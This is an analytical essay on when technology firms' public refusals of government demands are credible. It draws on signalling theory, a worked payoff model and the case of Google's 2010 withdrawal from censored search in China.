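# Public refusals by technology firms under state pressure: when they are credible and how they can be checked

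## What a public refusal is and how states press technology firms

A public refusal is a technology firm's open statement that it will not meet a particular government demand. Governments regularly ask these firms to hand over a suspect's emails, remove a post, leave forbidden topics out of search results or supply software to the armed forces. Firms mostly comply, but occasionally one refuses publicly. The best-known cases concern censored search in China, locked iPhones in the United States and the military use of AI models.

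Refusals of this sort are fairly recent. Eichensehr (2019), in *Digital Switzerlands*, traces how large American firms began to make them. After critics attacked Yahoo and Google for complicity in foreign governments' human rights abuses, the firms began to contest foreign governments' demands. In 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents on mass surveillance by American agencies, and the firms then began, at least sometimes, to contest the US government's demands too. Eichensehr warns that firms that moved from colluding with governments to countering them could easily move back.

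### Refusals and their near relations

In an early case from January 2006, Google refused to obey a subpoena (a legal order to hand over evidence) from the US government, which wanted the search queries of millions of users to support its case for an online child-protection law. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), Google called the demand unnecessary, overly broad and onerous, and argued that complying could expose trade secrets and identify users. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas without objection. Google eventually had to hand over some of the records but kept the rest.

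Whether Google broke its word by handing over some of what was demanded depends on its stated limit, which is what a firm says it will not do, including any conditions in the wording. An objection that a demand is too broad leaves room for a narrower one, so a partial handover can be consistent with the limit. A flat promise never to give search queries to any government would have left no such room.

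A firm's resolve is how much it is willing to lose before it gives up a stated limit. Two firms can publish the same promise never to unlock a customer's phone for the police, even though one would give way after losing ten million dollars and the other would hold out past a billion.

Several other things, including lobbying, look like public refusals. A lobbying position is about what the law should be, so a firm can campaign against a bill and obey it as soon as it takes effect without being inconsistent. Rozenshtein (2018), in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, treats this rallying of legislators and public opinion as a separate technique from fighting demands in court and designing products that make surveillance harder.

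A general statement of values does not specify a demand that the firm will refuse. In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a conference that technology companies should become a "Digital Switzerland", neutral among governments and committed to protecting users everywhere. Few later acts could plainly contradict that statement. Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives came closer to a refusal. He wrote that his company, Meta, was "ready to push back" if officials pressed it again as they had during the Covid-19 pandemic, but he did not say which demands it would refuse.

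A firm can also refuse quietly, telling only the officials who made the demand. In the first half of 2017, Facebook, Google and Twitter each produced at least some information for about 80 percent of the requests they received from US law enforcement. Some of the remaining requests were presumably refused, though others may have concerned accounts that held nothing useful, and the public saw only the percentage. A quiet refusal may protect the user as well as a public one, but outsiders cannot judge it, and the firm can reverse it without embarrassment.

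### Four kinds of pressure

The everyday form of pressure is a **binding legal order**, such as the warrant American prosecutors used in 2013 to seek emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. In six months of 2017, Facebook received 32,716 requests covering 52,280 accounts, including 19,393 search warrants and 7,632 subpoenas. Such orders in effect make firms help with law enforcement. Because little was known about how firms carry out this duty, Fang (2024), in *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries*, interviewed both the company staff who answer the orders and the agents who send them. Rozenshtein points out that firms have some freedom in how they respond. They decide how critically to read a request, how much procedure to insist on, and, by encrypting their products, how much they are able to hand over.

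A firm that simply disobeys an order risks fines and a finding of contempt of court in every country where it has assets or operations. It can instead contest the order first, so many refusals are only refusals to comply before a higher court has ruled. The firm is usually allowed to speak about the order unless it comes with a secrecy order, which is a legal ban on disclosing the demand.

A **threat to market access** targets a firm's right to do business in a country, so the firm could lose all its customers there. When Google opened google.cn in January 2006, for instance, it accepted Chinese censorship law and filtered out terms such as "human rights" and "democracy". Eichensehr considers this the weak point of Smith's comparison of technology firms to Switzerland, because a firm sometimes has to choose between leaving a market and submitting to its laws, and Switzerland never does. The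 firm is usually allowed to speak about the pressure, and Google complied openly. Speaking is still risky, because the officials the firm criticises may also decide whether it stays.

A state that is a large customer can press a firm without passing a law. The Pentagon is the US government's biggest buyer of technology, and *AI policy's new power center* (Axios, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's conditions for winning contracts can become de facto rules well beyond military systems. An example is its break with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, in a dispute over the company's limits on military use. The Pentagon went further than cancelling a contract and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to be given that label, according to Northeastern University (2026). Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management at Northeastern, said that this "creates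 a new reality" for firms that work with federal agencies.

The announcement also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from commercial activity with Anthropic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the most likely legal basis is a procurement statute that covers contracts for specific national security systems, which is much narrower than the announced ban. Private companies began to move away from Anthropic's tools within days, which shows that a threat can take effect before anyone has established how much of it is lawful. Whether a supplier may speak publicly depends on its contract and on classification rules, and a supplier that hopes for another contract has reason to keep quiet even if it is allowed to speak.

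The last form of pressure is the **informal threat** of regulation or punishment. In 2025, for example, US officials pressed Facebook and Apple to remove a group and an app through which people shared sightings and videos of immigration agents. Research on such threats goes back decades and covers banks, broadcasters, electricity companies and breakfast cereals. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) defines a threat of regulation as any statement or action, public or private, by which officials express or imply that they want someone they have regulatory power over to behave differently. Under this definition, officials can make a threat without mentioning a penalty.

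That definition is so broad that it includes a good deal of ordinary persuasion. American courts try to separate persuasion, which they allow, from coercion, which they do not. Álvarez Ugarte considers the line somewhat fictitious, since an official's words always have the power of the state behind them. The legal scholar Tim Wu has defended threats as better than badly designed rules when an industry is changing too fast for regulators to understand it. The main issue is that informal pressure is less visible than legislation. Legislators debate a bill in public, where people it would harm can object, but an official can get by telephone what the legislature has refused. After Congress dropped two online piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, large internet firms "voluntarily" adopted some of their provisions.

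Internet firms are unusually exposed to this kind of pressure. They depend on laws that shield them from liability for what their users post, and legislators can repeal those laws. Competition and data-protection authorities can also hurt them. In 2017 Senator Dianne Feinstein told platforms that they must deal with the misuse of their services, "or we will". Firms are free to talk about such pressure, but they usually prefer to repair the relationship. In 2021, after President Biden accused platforms of "killing people" with Covid-19 misinformation, Facebook officials asked how to get back into the White House's "good graces". Mark Zuckerberg waited until 2024 to say publicly that the pressure had been wrong and that he regretted not having been more outspoken.

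Outsiders may see little of this pressure. Álvarez Ugarte sorted by type the 92 events of 2021 that a court described in *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of coercing social media firms. Emails accounted for 51, meetings for 14 and calls for two, so nearly three quarters took place in private. Public statements by officials or companies made up another 23. A judge chose those events, critics have called the judge's account of them misleading, and the Supreme Court found the record insufficient, so the count is better evidence of where such conversations happen than of whether officials coerced firms. Such pressure is not confined to one American party. The Washington Times (2026) called the dispute over the immigration app a "striking mirror image" of the Biden case, and reported that the Trump administration had agreed in a March 2026 consent decree not to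 coerce social media firms into removing content.

### Who is listening

A refusal has several audiences, and each wants to learn something different. Officials in the state that made the demand want to know whether a heavier fine or a cancelled contract would change the firm's answer, or whether they should settle for less. Users want to know whether the limit the firm has set covers them and whether it will hold when nobody is watching. They can leave if they are not convinced, as foreign customers of American firms did after the Snowden leaks. Staff want to know whether their employer means what it says, and they are better placed than most to find out. An AT&T engineer was the first to reveal the company's secret help to the National Security Agency.

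Investors ask how much the refusal will cost and for how long. They have some basis for asking because most of the large firms are incorporated in Delaware, where legal doctrine treats profit for shareholders as a company's only valid purpose. *Cooperation or Resistance?* concedes that this rule is close to unenforceable.

When a firm refuses one government, other governments want to know whether they could get what the first was denied. In 2016, when the FBI wanted a tool to unlock an iPhone, Apple's lawyers told an American court that once the tool existed, it was "only a matter of time before foreign governments demand the same tool." In Eichensehr's account, a neutral firm commits to doing for Washington only what it would do for every government, so a concession to one becomes a precedent for the rest.

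Rival firms watch these disputes in case the state presses them next. During the Anthropic dispute, executives and investors across the industry feared a "partial nationalization" of AI, a phrase that Loyola University Chicago's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* takes from Politico's reporting. A rival may also see a chance to win the customer, because a customer refused by one supplier will look for another.

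These interests conflict. Evidence that a firm would bear huge losses reassures its users but worries its shareholders, so a firm addressing both at once has a motive to choose wording that each can interpret as it likes.

### Why a refusal is hard to judge

Outsiders hear a firm's public refusal but seldom see what the firm does. They can see whether a product leaves a market or a case reaches court, but mostly not whether the firm answered a warrant in full or what its lawyers agreed with an agency by email.

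A firm benefits when people believe its refusal. After 2013 a commitment to privacy became a valuable marketing tool. Rozenshtein thinks that on the whole these firms do constrain surveillance, but warns that they may use their opposition "to generate trust that may ultimately prove unearned". Google announced its 2006 refusal days before it launched the censored Chinese site, for which human rights groups condemned it, and many commentators concluded that Google was polishing its reputation at home. Perhaps it was, but the government still failed to get all the records it wanted, so a refusal can be real even when it is self-interested.

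Firms also choose when to resist. Eichensehr finds that they challenge governments when they can credibly claim to be protecting users and have a viable legal argument, and that they comply without resistance when they see users and governments on the same side. Public refusals therefore come disproportionately from cases in which resisting looked both popular and winnable, so they are a poor guide to what a firm will do when resisting is neither.

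It can be just as hard to tell when a firm has given way. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* (2026) documents the case over the immigration group and app. The group's founder and the app's maker sued the officials, and in April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He relied on three facts, quoted by Law & Crime: Facebook and Apple had earlier reviewed the material and found that it met their rules, they removed it immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials then publicly took credit. In a passage printed by the Miami Herald, he wrote that the officials' statements might not be direct threats to prosecute but were "intimations of a threat".

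If the officials had kept quiet, outsiders would have known only that Apple changed its mind. Apple gave a different explanation. It still said in September 2026 that it had removed ICE-tracking apps for safety, according to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025) records that Google removed a related app on the same day in October 2025 that Apple removed ICEBlock, the best known of these apps, and that Google said the Justice Department had not approached it. The officials' explanation and Apple's could both be true. No trial will test them, because the government settled the lawsuit in November and agreed to make the judge's order against further pressure permanent, as Focal News' *Trump administration backs off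 effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reported.

Anyone judging a public refusal therefore has to ask both whether it reveals the firm's resolve and whether the firm is keeping the limit it stated. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a firm that meant its refusal may give way a year later under pressure nobody foresaw, and one that never meant it may keep its limit for years because no government pushes again.

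## When a refusal carries information: cheap talk and costly signals

Firms differ in how much they value keeping a stated limit. A weak firm values it little and will give way once the pressure becomes uncomfortable, but it can refuse in the same words as a resolute firm, which values it highly. Both want the public to think them resolute, so outsiders cannot tell them apart by their statements alone.

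Economists and political scientists have studied this sort of problem for half a century, mostly in job applicants and in states close to war. Their advice, roughly, is to look at what the firm loses by refusing and then ask whether a weak firm would have accepted the same loss. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. A costly signal is an act that a resolute firm will take and a weak firm will not, because of what the firm would lose by it. A refusal that brings large losses is therefore not a costly signal if a weak firm would have accepted them too.

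### Job applicants and their education

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. In the paper's example, members of one group are worth 1 to the employer and members of another are worth 2. Applicants can buy education, which does not make them more productive in this example. Each unit costs members of the less productive group 1 in money, time and effort, and members of the more productive group half as much.

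Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays accordingly. A less productive applicant who gets 1.5 units ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than taking the wage of 1 with no education. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so gets the 1.5 units. The employer's belief turns out to be right, so nobody has a reason to change. Spence calls this an equilibrium, meaning a set of beliefs confirmed by the behaviour they produce. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants equally well, but a higher one makes the productive applicants waste more on education.

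Spence's model also has equilibria in which everybody buys education and the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the employer pays the average value, 1.5, to anyone with at least 0.4 units and only 1 to anyone with less. After the cost of education, the less productive applicants get 1.1 by buying 0.4 units and the more productive ones get 1.3, so they all buy. Someone who saw only the tuition fees might wrongly think that education distinguished the more productive applicants from the rest.

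Education could never be informative if it cost both groups the same. A difference in cost is necessary, but Spence shows that it is not sufficient, because the available costs also have to be the right size. For example, if applicants could get only one or three units of education, three would be too many to be worthwhile for the productive applicants, and one would not set them apart.

This argument applies to refusals with a small adjustment. A state may impose the same fine on a resolute firm and a weak one, but the resolute firm keeps a limit it cares about, so it loses less on balance by refusing.

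Spence deliberately wrote about people who enter the market seldom and in large numbers, and so have no reason to build a reputation for honest signalling. For them, he remarks, signalling costs serve the function that reputation serves for more prominent participants. The large technology firms are prominent, and the same governments come back to them every year. A firm with a long record of keeping its limits can probably convince people with smaller sacrifices than a new firm can, though a record of easy cases counts for little.

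### When talk is enough

Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker wants to be believed only if the claim is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company, Rayco, that has to give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If she would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding one with low ability, she will tell the truth, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whatever the truth is, and Rayco should ignore her claim.

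Users who hear a refusal are mostly in the same position as Rayco when it has a well-paid job to fill, because a weak firm wants to seem resolute to them just as much as a resolute firm does. Admissions of compliance are easier to believe. Users had little reason to doubt Google when it admitted censoring its Chinese site, since a firm gains nothing with users by seeming more obedient than it is. It may, however, want officials to think it more obedient than it is.

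Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the speaker wants to shade the truth a little. In their model a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects both of them. They proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only the interval in which the truth lies. (Nearly forty years later Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in one of the proofs and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

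Suppose, for example, that a firm's resolve lies somewhere from 0 to 100, that officials consider every value equally likely, and that the firm always wants them to believe its resolve is 10 points higher than it is. The firm does not want to seem immovable, because officials might then ban its product without bargaining. If it named an exact figure, officials would subtract 10, the firm would add another 10 to compensate, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

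Two vague messages can still convey some information. Suppose a firm wants officials to believe its resolve is 10 points higher than it is. Officials take "we have concerns" to mean a resolve between 0 and 30 and "we will fight this" to mean one between 30 and 100, and they act on the midpoints, 15 and 65. A firm with a resolve of 20 would like them to believe 30. "We have concerns" leaves them 15 points too low and "we will fight this" leaves them 35 points too high, so the firm chooses the honest message. A firm with a resolve of 40 would like them to believe 50, so it does better with "we will fight this". A firm at exactly 30 does equally well with either. Three distinct messages would not be credible in this example, and if the firm wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, talk would convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that talk can convey more information when the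 two sides' interests are closer.

Farrell and Rabin add that there is always another equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker, knowing this, babbles. They consider this equilibrium absurd for people who share a language. Real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also observe that people do not seem to lie as much as game theory suggests they should. This may not be true of a statement that lawyers and a communications department have spent a week on.

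### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divided the costly signals of political leaders into two types. A leader can sink costs by immediately doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops, and he cannot recover the money whatever happens next. Or he can tie his hands by exposing himself to a later penalty if he backs down, typically by making a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost, and the leader avoids it if the other side never challenges him.

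In Fearon's game, a defender and a challenger each privately know how much they value the disputed thing. The defender chooses how large a signal to send, and the challenger sees it and decides whether to challenge. If challenged, the defender either fights or gives way. The defender bears the cost of a sunk-cost signal in every outcome, but bears the cost of a signal that ties its hands only if it gives way after a challenge.

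In the equilibria of both versions, leaders never bluff, meaning that no leader sends a signal and then gives way. To see roughly why, suppose that some leaders who would give way sent a modest sunk-cost signal. A leader who meant to fight would then gain by sending a larger signal that the bluffers would not match, and the challenger would come to treat a modest signal as a sign of weakness. With tied hands, an audience cost large enough to impress the challenger is also large enough to make the leader prefer fighting to giving way, so a leader who created such a cost intending to bluff would end up choosing to fight.

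Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, although this makes war more likely from the outset. Tying hands does no harm when the other side yields, but when it does not, a leader can end up fighting over something he would otherwise have let go. A firm that makes a very public promise to its users runs the same risk. If the government persists with its demand, the promise can push the firm out of a market that it would rather have kept through a quiet compromise.

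His model rules out bluffing, but that reasoning does not hold in every real case, a puzzle he left open. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models two effects of mobilising troops together. The state pays for the troops whatever happens, and it becomes more likely to win if war comes. With both effects in the model, bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium. Firms' refusals usually combine different effects too. A firm that closes its office in the country whose demand it refuses loses the office, and it also leaves that country with less to threaten.

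Firms can also bluff more simply through hidden compliance, which means refusing in public while secretly giving the state what it wants. Everyone can see when a leader threatens war and then backs down, but a firm that promises not to hand over messages and then hands them over may never be caught. An audience cost does nothing to deter hidden compliance if the audience never finds out.

### Instalments and refunds

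Fearon's two types, sunk costs and tied hands, differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that combining these distinctions gives four types, and that the international relations literature had discussed only Fearon's two. He called the others instalment costs and reducible costs.

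The sender must pay instalment costs in the future whatever it does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. The sender pays reducible costs at once but gets something back if it follows through. Quek's examples include the evacuation of military families and the preparation of hospitals during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Neither made an American victory more likely, but both made a war less costly to fight and the threat of war more believable as a result. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties shortly before he proposed a settlement.

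A firm can incur all four kinds of cost. Money already spent on resisting a demand is a sunk cost, and a public pledge is a tied-hands cost. Keeping a legal team to contest every future order is an instalment cost, at least if the firm actually keeps it. Redesigning a product so that the next refusal costs less is a reducible cost.

Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults, recruited in December 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one type of cost and one of three amounts, 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". The appendix to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* gives the wording. The tied-hands group, for example, read that X would face no cost if it carried out its threat and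 a cost of 0, 2 or 10 if it did not. Everyone then judged how likely X was to carry out the threat, which Quek scored from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Score at cost 0 | Score at cost 2 | Score at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
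| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it follows through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Sunk costs and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high. Threats with low costs of these kinds scored slightly below threats with no cost, though the difference could be chance. For instalment costs, the difference between no cost and the highest cost was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Quek infers that people discount future costs. Only reducible costs raised the score from no cost to low and again from low to high.

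Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the phrasing evidently affected the scores a lot. At a cost of 0, all four types describe the same threat, one that costs nothing to make or to break, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. For every type except reducible costs, that gap of 1.34 points is bigger than the effect of going from no cost to the highest cost.

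The respondents were also judging two unnamed countries and were given the cost as a number, which a firm's customers never are. Quek left the countries unnamed because national reputations would have confounded the result. He also cites a study in which a sample of elites responded to costly signals much as the general public did.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four types to AI. It classes public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems as an instalment cost, and investment in interpretable models as a reducible cost. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. That definition suits tied hands, but a sender bears sunk and instalment costs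 whether or not it backs down, so a reader who relied on the definition could overlook what a firm has already lost.

One of CSET's case studies covers companies, including Anthropic, which had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back until another company had released a product of similar ability. CSET treated the lost revenue as an instalment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, saying the company had worried about starting an arms race.

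Spence's condition is harder to satisfy here than CSET's treatment suggests. A cautious company would have waited, but so would a company that thought its product was unfinished or did not foresee how popular chatbots would become. The size of the sacrifice became obvious only after ChatGPT succeeded, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic knew it was giving up.

### A model of one refusal

A small model combines these ideas for a firm that faces a government demand. The firm has three options, with payoffs in millions of dollars.

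A firm can comply openly, which yields 0. It can refuse and keep refusing, which yields v + b − c, where v is the value it puts on keeping the limit, b is the commercial gain from refusing (from customers who approve, for instance) and c is the state's penalty. Or it can refuse in public and comply in secret, gaining b and avoiding the penalty but losing A if outsiders find out. If the chance of exposure is q, hidden compliance yields b − qA on average.

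This example leaves out hidden compliance and sets the penalty c at 100 and the commercial gain b at 30. A resolute firm with v = 90 gets 90 + 30 − 100 = 20 by holding, so it refuses. A weak firm with v = 20 would get 20 + 30 − 100 = −50, so it complies. Anyone who sees a refusal can therefore conclude that the firm is resolute. If the commercial gain is 90 instead, the weak firm gets 20 + 90 − 100 = 10 by holding and refuses too. Both firms still pay the penalty of 100, but outsiders can't tell them apart by their refusals. A firm prefers holding to open compliance when v is greater than c − b, so a refusal separates the two firms only when c − b lies between the weak firm's v and the resolute firm's.

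Hidden compliance changes the picture. Go back to b = 30 and let exposure cost the firm A = 200.

| Option | Resolute firm (v = 90) | Weak firm (v = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Comply openly | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse and hold (b = 30) | 20 | −50 |
| Refuse and hold (b = 90) | 80 | 10 |
| Hidden compliance (b = 30, q = 0.1) | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden compliance (b = 30, q = 0.2) | −10 | −10 |

At a 10 percent chance of exposure, the weak firm does best by refusing in public and complying in secret. At 20 percent it would lose by doing so, so it complies openly. The switch comes at q = b/A, which is 15 percent here. The resolute firm prefers refusing to secretly complying only if v + qA is greater than c, so with these numbers it would also comply in secret if the chance of exposure were below 5 percent. With no chance of exposure, it would get 30 by complying in secret and 20 by refusing.

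The commercial gain b does not appear in that last condition because the firm collects it either way. So if exposure is unlikely enough, even a firm that cares a good deal about its limit will give way when the penalty exceeds the value it puts on that limit.

How far a refusal should move an outsider's belief depends on how many weak firms also refuse. In a group of 100 firms, 50 resolute and 50 weak, the chance that a given firm is resolute starts at 50 percent. If all the resolute firms refuse and one weak firm in five copies them, 50 of the 60 refusals come from resolute firms, so the chance that a refusing firm is resolute is 83 percent. If every weak firm refuses as well, that chance stays at 50 percent.

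The initial share of resolute firms also matters. If only 20 of the 100 firms are resolute and one in five weak firms copies them, 36 firms refuse, and 20 of those (56 percent) are resolute. Someone who begins by distrusting the whole industry should therefore still have doubts after a refusal, even one that most weak firms would not have made.

Suppose 50 of 100 firms are resolute and 50 are weak, and secret compliance has a 10 percent chance of being exposed (q = 0.1). The weak firms all refuse in public and comply in secret, so a public refusal leaves the chance that a firm is resolute at 50 percent. Once 10 percent of the weak firms have been caught, 45 remain alongside the 50 resolute firms, and the chance that a firm with no scandal is resolute is 50/95, or about 53 percent. A clean record is therefore poor evidence when secret compliance is unlikely to be exposed. Secrecy orders lower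 q, and some technical designs raise it.

So far b has been fixed, but customers reward a refusal because they believe it, and they should stop if they learn that every firm refuses. Suppose again that there is no hidden compliance. Let b be 90 when customers are certain that a refusing firm is resolute, and let it fall in proportion to their belief. If all the weak firms refuse, the belief is 50 percent and b is only 45. A weak firm then gets 20 + 45 − 100 = −35, so it stops copying. If no weak firms refuse, b is 90 and copying yields 10 again. Weak firms are indifferent when b is 80, which requires a belief of 80/90, or 89 percent. With equal numbers of both types, that means one weak firm in eight copies. This is Spence's self-confirming belief again, with customers in place of the employer. At this balance, refusals are informative but never conclusive. The result requires customers to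 judge well how common bluffing is, which is a demanding assumption.

### Who sets the penalty and who can see it

The state sets the penalty for a refusal and is also one of the parties listening, whereas in Spence's example nobody chooses what education costs. With b = 30, only penalties between 50 and 120 separate the weak firm from the resolute one. Below 50 the weak firm refuses as well, since 20 + 30 exceeds the penalty. Above 120 the resolute firm also complies, and an outsider would be wrong to conclude that it never cared. A government that sets a very heavy penalty may get what it wants, but nobody learns how much resolve the firm had.

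Firms also have to guess the penalty in advance. Suppose the weak firm expects a penalty of 40. Refusing seems to yield 20 + 30 − 40 = 10, so it refuses. The state then announces a penalty of 100, and the firm gives in because refusing would now mean a loss of 50. Outsiders therefore learn much more from whether a firm still refuses once it knows the penalty than from its first announcement. Such surprises are likely where a government has no settled law to apply. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (2026), the United States still lacks comprehensive federal AI laws, which leaves the government to "ad hoc legal contortions" with export controls and supply chain risk designations.

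Outsiders cannot see v and can only estimate the other quantities. An observer who thinks a refusal brought the firm 30 in new business, when it brought 90, will conclude without evidence that the firm is resolute. Eichensehr finds that firms pick popular and winnable fights, which makes this mistake likely because b is large and expected c is small in those cases. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may understand costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. How much customers punish a firm that breaks its word (A in the model) is also uncertain, and the dispute over Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone is relevant to this question.

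Observers can also miss a real signal. In a 2016 study, Quek had participants play a signalling game with incentives. Those he had randomly given high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but the receivers were equally likely to give way with or without the signal.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) raise the most serious doubt about sunk costs. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and argue that burning money would not help. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from lulling its rivals, so it would pay any sunk cost that the restrained state would pay. They think instalment costs fail for the same reason.

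A firm that publicly refuses a government's demand tells the government that it will resist, as Fearon's defender does. It also tells its users that it will not betray them later, which is closer to Patell and Guest's case. A firm that intends to cooperate in secret may value its users' trust more than an honest firm does, because trusting users provide the data that the state wants. Such a firm would willingly pay for an expensive advertising campaign about privacy.

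Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about reducible costs. One of their ideas is an escrow, in which a state deposits assets and gets them back only if it keeps its commitment. A firm could similarly deposit money that would go to its users if it broke its stated limit. In the model, a deposit of 100 raises A from 200 to 300, which eliminates the weak firm's gain from hidden compliance if the chance of exposure is 10 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, A would have to reach 3,000 to do the same, so a deposit is not much use unless somebody can check whether the firm kept its limit.

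Patell and Guest also question the assumption, shared by all these models, that a sender's type stays the same. Decision-makers can leave or change their minds. A new owner might value the limit at 60 where the old one valued it at 90. The firm that used to gain 20 by holding would now lose 10, and it would give in to a penalty it had withstood before. If one resolute firm in ten turns weak each year and no weak firm turns resolute, an 83 percent belief that a firm is resolute should fall to about 61 percent after three years.

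## Costs paid at once: Google's withdrawal from search in mainland China

Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine in 2010 and lost business almost at once. Six years later, some of its staff were building a new censored search engine for China. People often cite the 2010 decision as proof that a technology firm will give up business for its principles, which makes the case a good test of what a sunk cost can prove.

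### The reservation of 2006

Until 2006 Google served Chinese users from abroad, through a Chinese-language version of google.com. In the autumn of 2002 the site was unavailable in China for about two weeks. Google refused to compromise and access largely returned, but Chinese internet providers kept filtering the traffic. Schrage (2006), in *Testimony of Google Inc*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the site was unreachable about 10 percent of the time and that its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's market share had risen from 2.5 percent in 2003 to 46 percent in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30 percent.

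Only servers inside China would solve the problem, and running them required an operating licence that obliged the holder to censor. Google accepted this and launched google.cn in January 2006, on the conditions that it would tell users whenever it had removed results, keep its email and blogging services outside China, and leave the unfiltered google.com available. It estimated that censorship would affect fewer than 2 percent of searches.

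Schrage, who ran Google's public affairs, also said that Google would monitor new laws and other restrictions, and that if it could not achieve its objectives, "we will not hesitate to reconsider our approach to China." He promised only to reconsider, and he named no event that would trigger this. A few weeks earlier, McLaughlin (2006) had written in *Google in China*, a post on the company's blog, that "We're in this for the long haul." Both staying and leaving would have been consistent with what Google said that winter.

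Chinese demands then grew. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Google in China*, a 2018 investigation, draws on interviews with more than 18 current and former employees. In it, former engineer Brandon Downey says the number of terms Google had to filter rose from a few hundred in 2006 to 10,000 by the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Officials also asked Google to commit to pulling any news article that offended them within 15 minutes. Google's news search, unlike its web search, did not tell users when results were missing, so Google was not fully keeping its promise of disclosure. Another former engineer, Vijay Boyapati, said staff did not know about this either.

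### From refusal to landing page

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack on its systems that came from China. The attackers stole intellectual property, and Google believed that one of their main goals was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. They got into only two accounts and saw only details such as subject lines. Google also found that other people had routinely been reading the email of dozens of activists, probably through phishing or malware.

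On 12 January 2010, Google announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that it was "no longer willing to continue censoring our results on Google.cn" and would ask the Chinese government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine. It accepted that it might have to close the site and perhaps its Chinese offices. The refusal covered only search results on that site and did not commit Google to leaving China.

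During ten weeks of talks, Chinese officials made it clear that self-censorship was, in Google's words, "a non-negotiable legal requirement." On 22 March Google began redirecting google.cn visitors to its Hong Kong site, where Chinese law did not require it to censor. Its researchers and some of its sales staff stayed on the mainland. A Chinese official told the state news agency that Google had broken a written promise.

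Users noticed less change than the headlines suggested. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google China pullout* compared searches for "tank man", the protester photographed in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, on Google's old mainland site and its Hong Kong site. The Hong Kong site, which Google did not censor, listed most of the results that the old site had left out, but the state's own filters still blocked the pages when mainland users clicked on them.

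The licence was due to expire at the end of June, and officials warned that they would not renew it if the automatic redirect continued. Google replaced the redirect with a landing page where users had to click a link to reach the Hong Kong site. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, said that without a licence Google would "effectively go dark in China" (Index on Censorship, *Google adopt "new approach" in Chinese censorship battle*, 2010). The government renewed the licence. The new page also linked to music, translation and product search (Weintraub, *Google gets Chinese license*, 2010).

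This last episode is informative because by June Google knew what it stood to lose by keeping the redirect. It gave up the redirect but still did not censor results. The landing page does not appear to break any commitment in the January statement, though a sceptic could call it a retreat.

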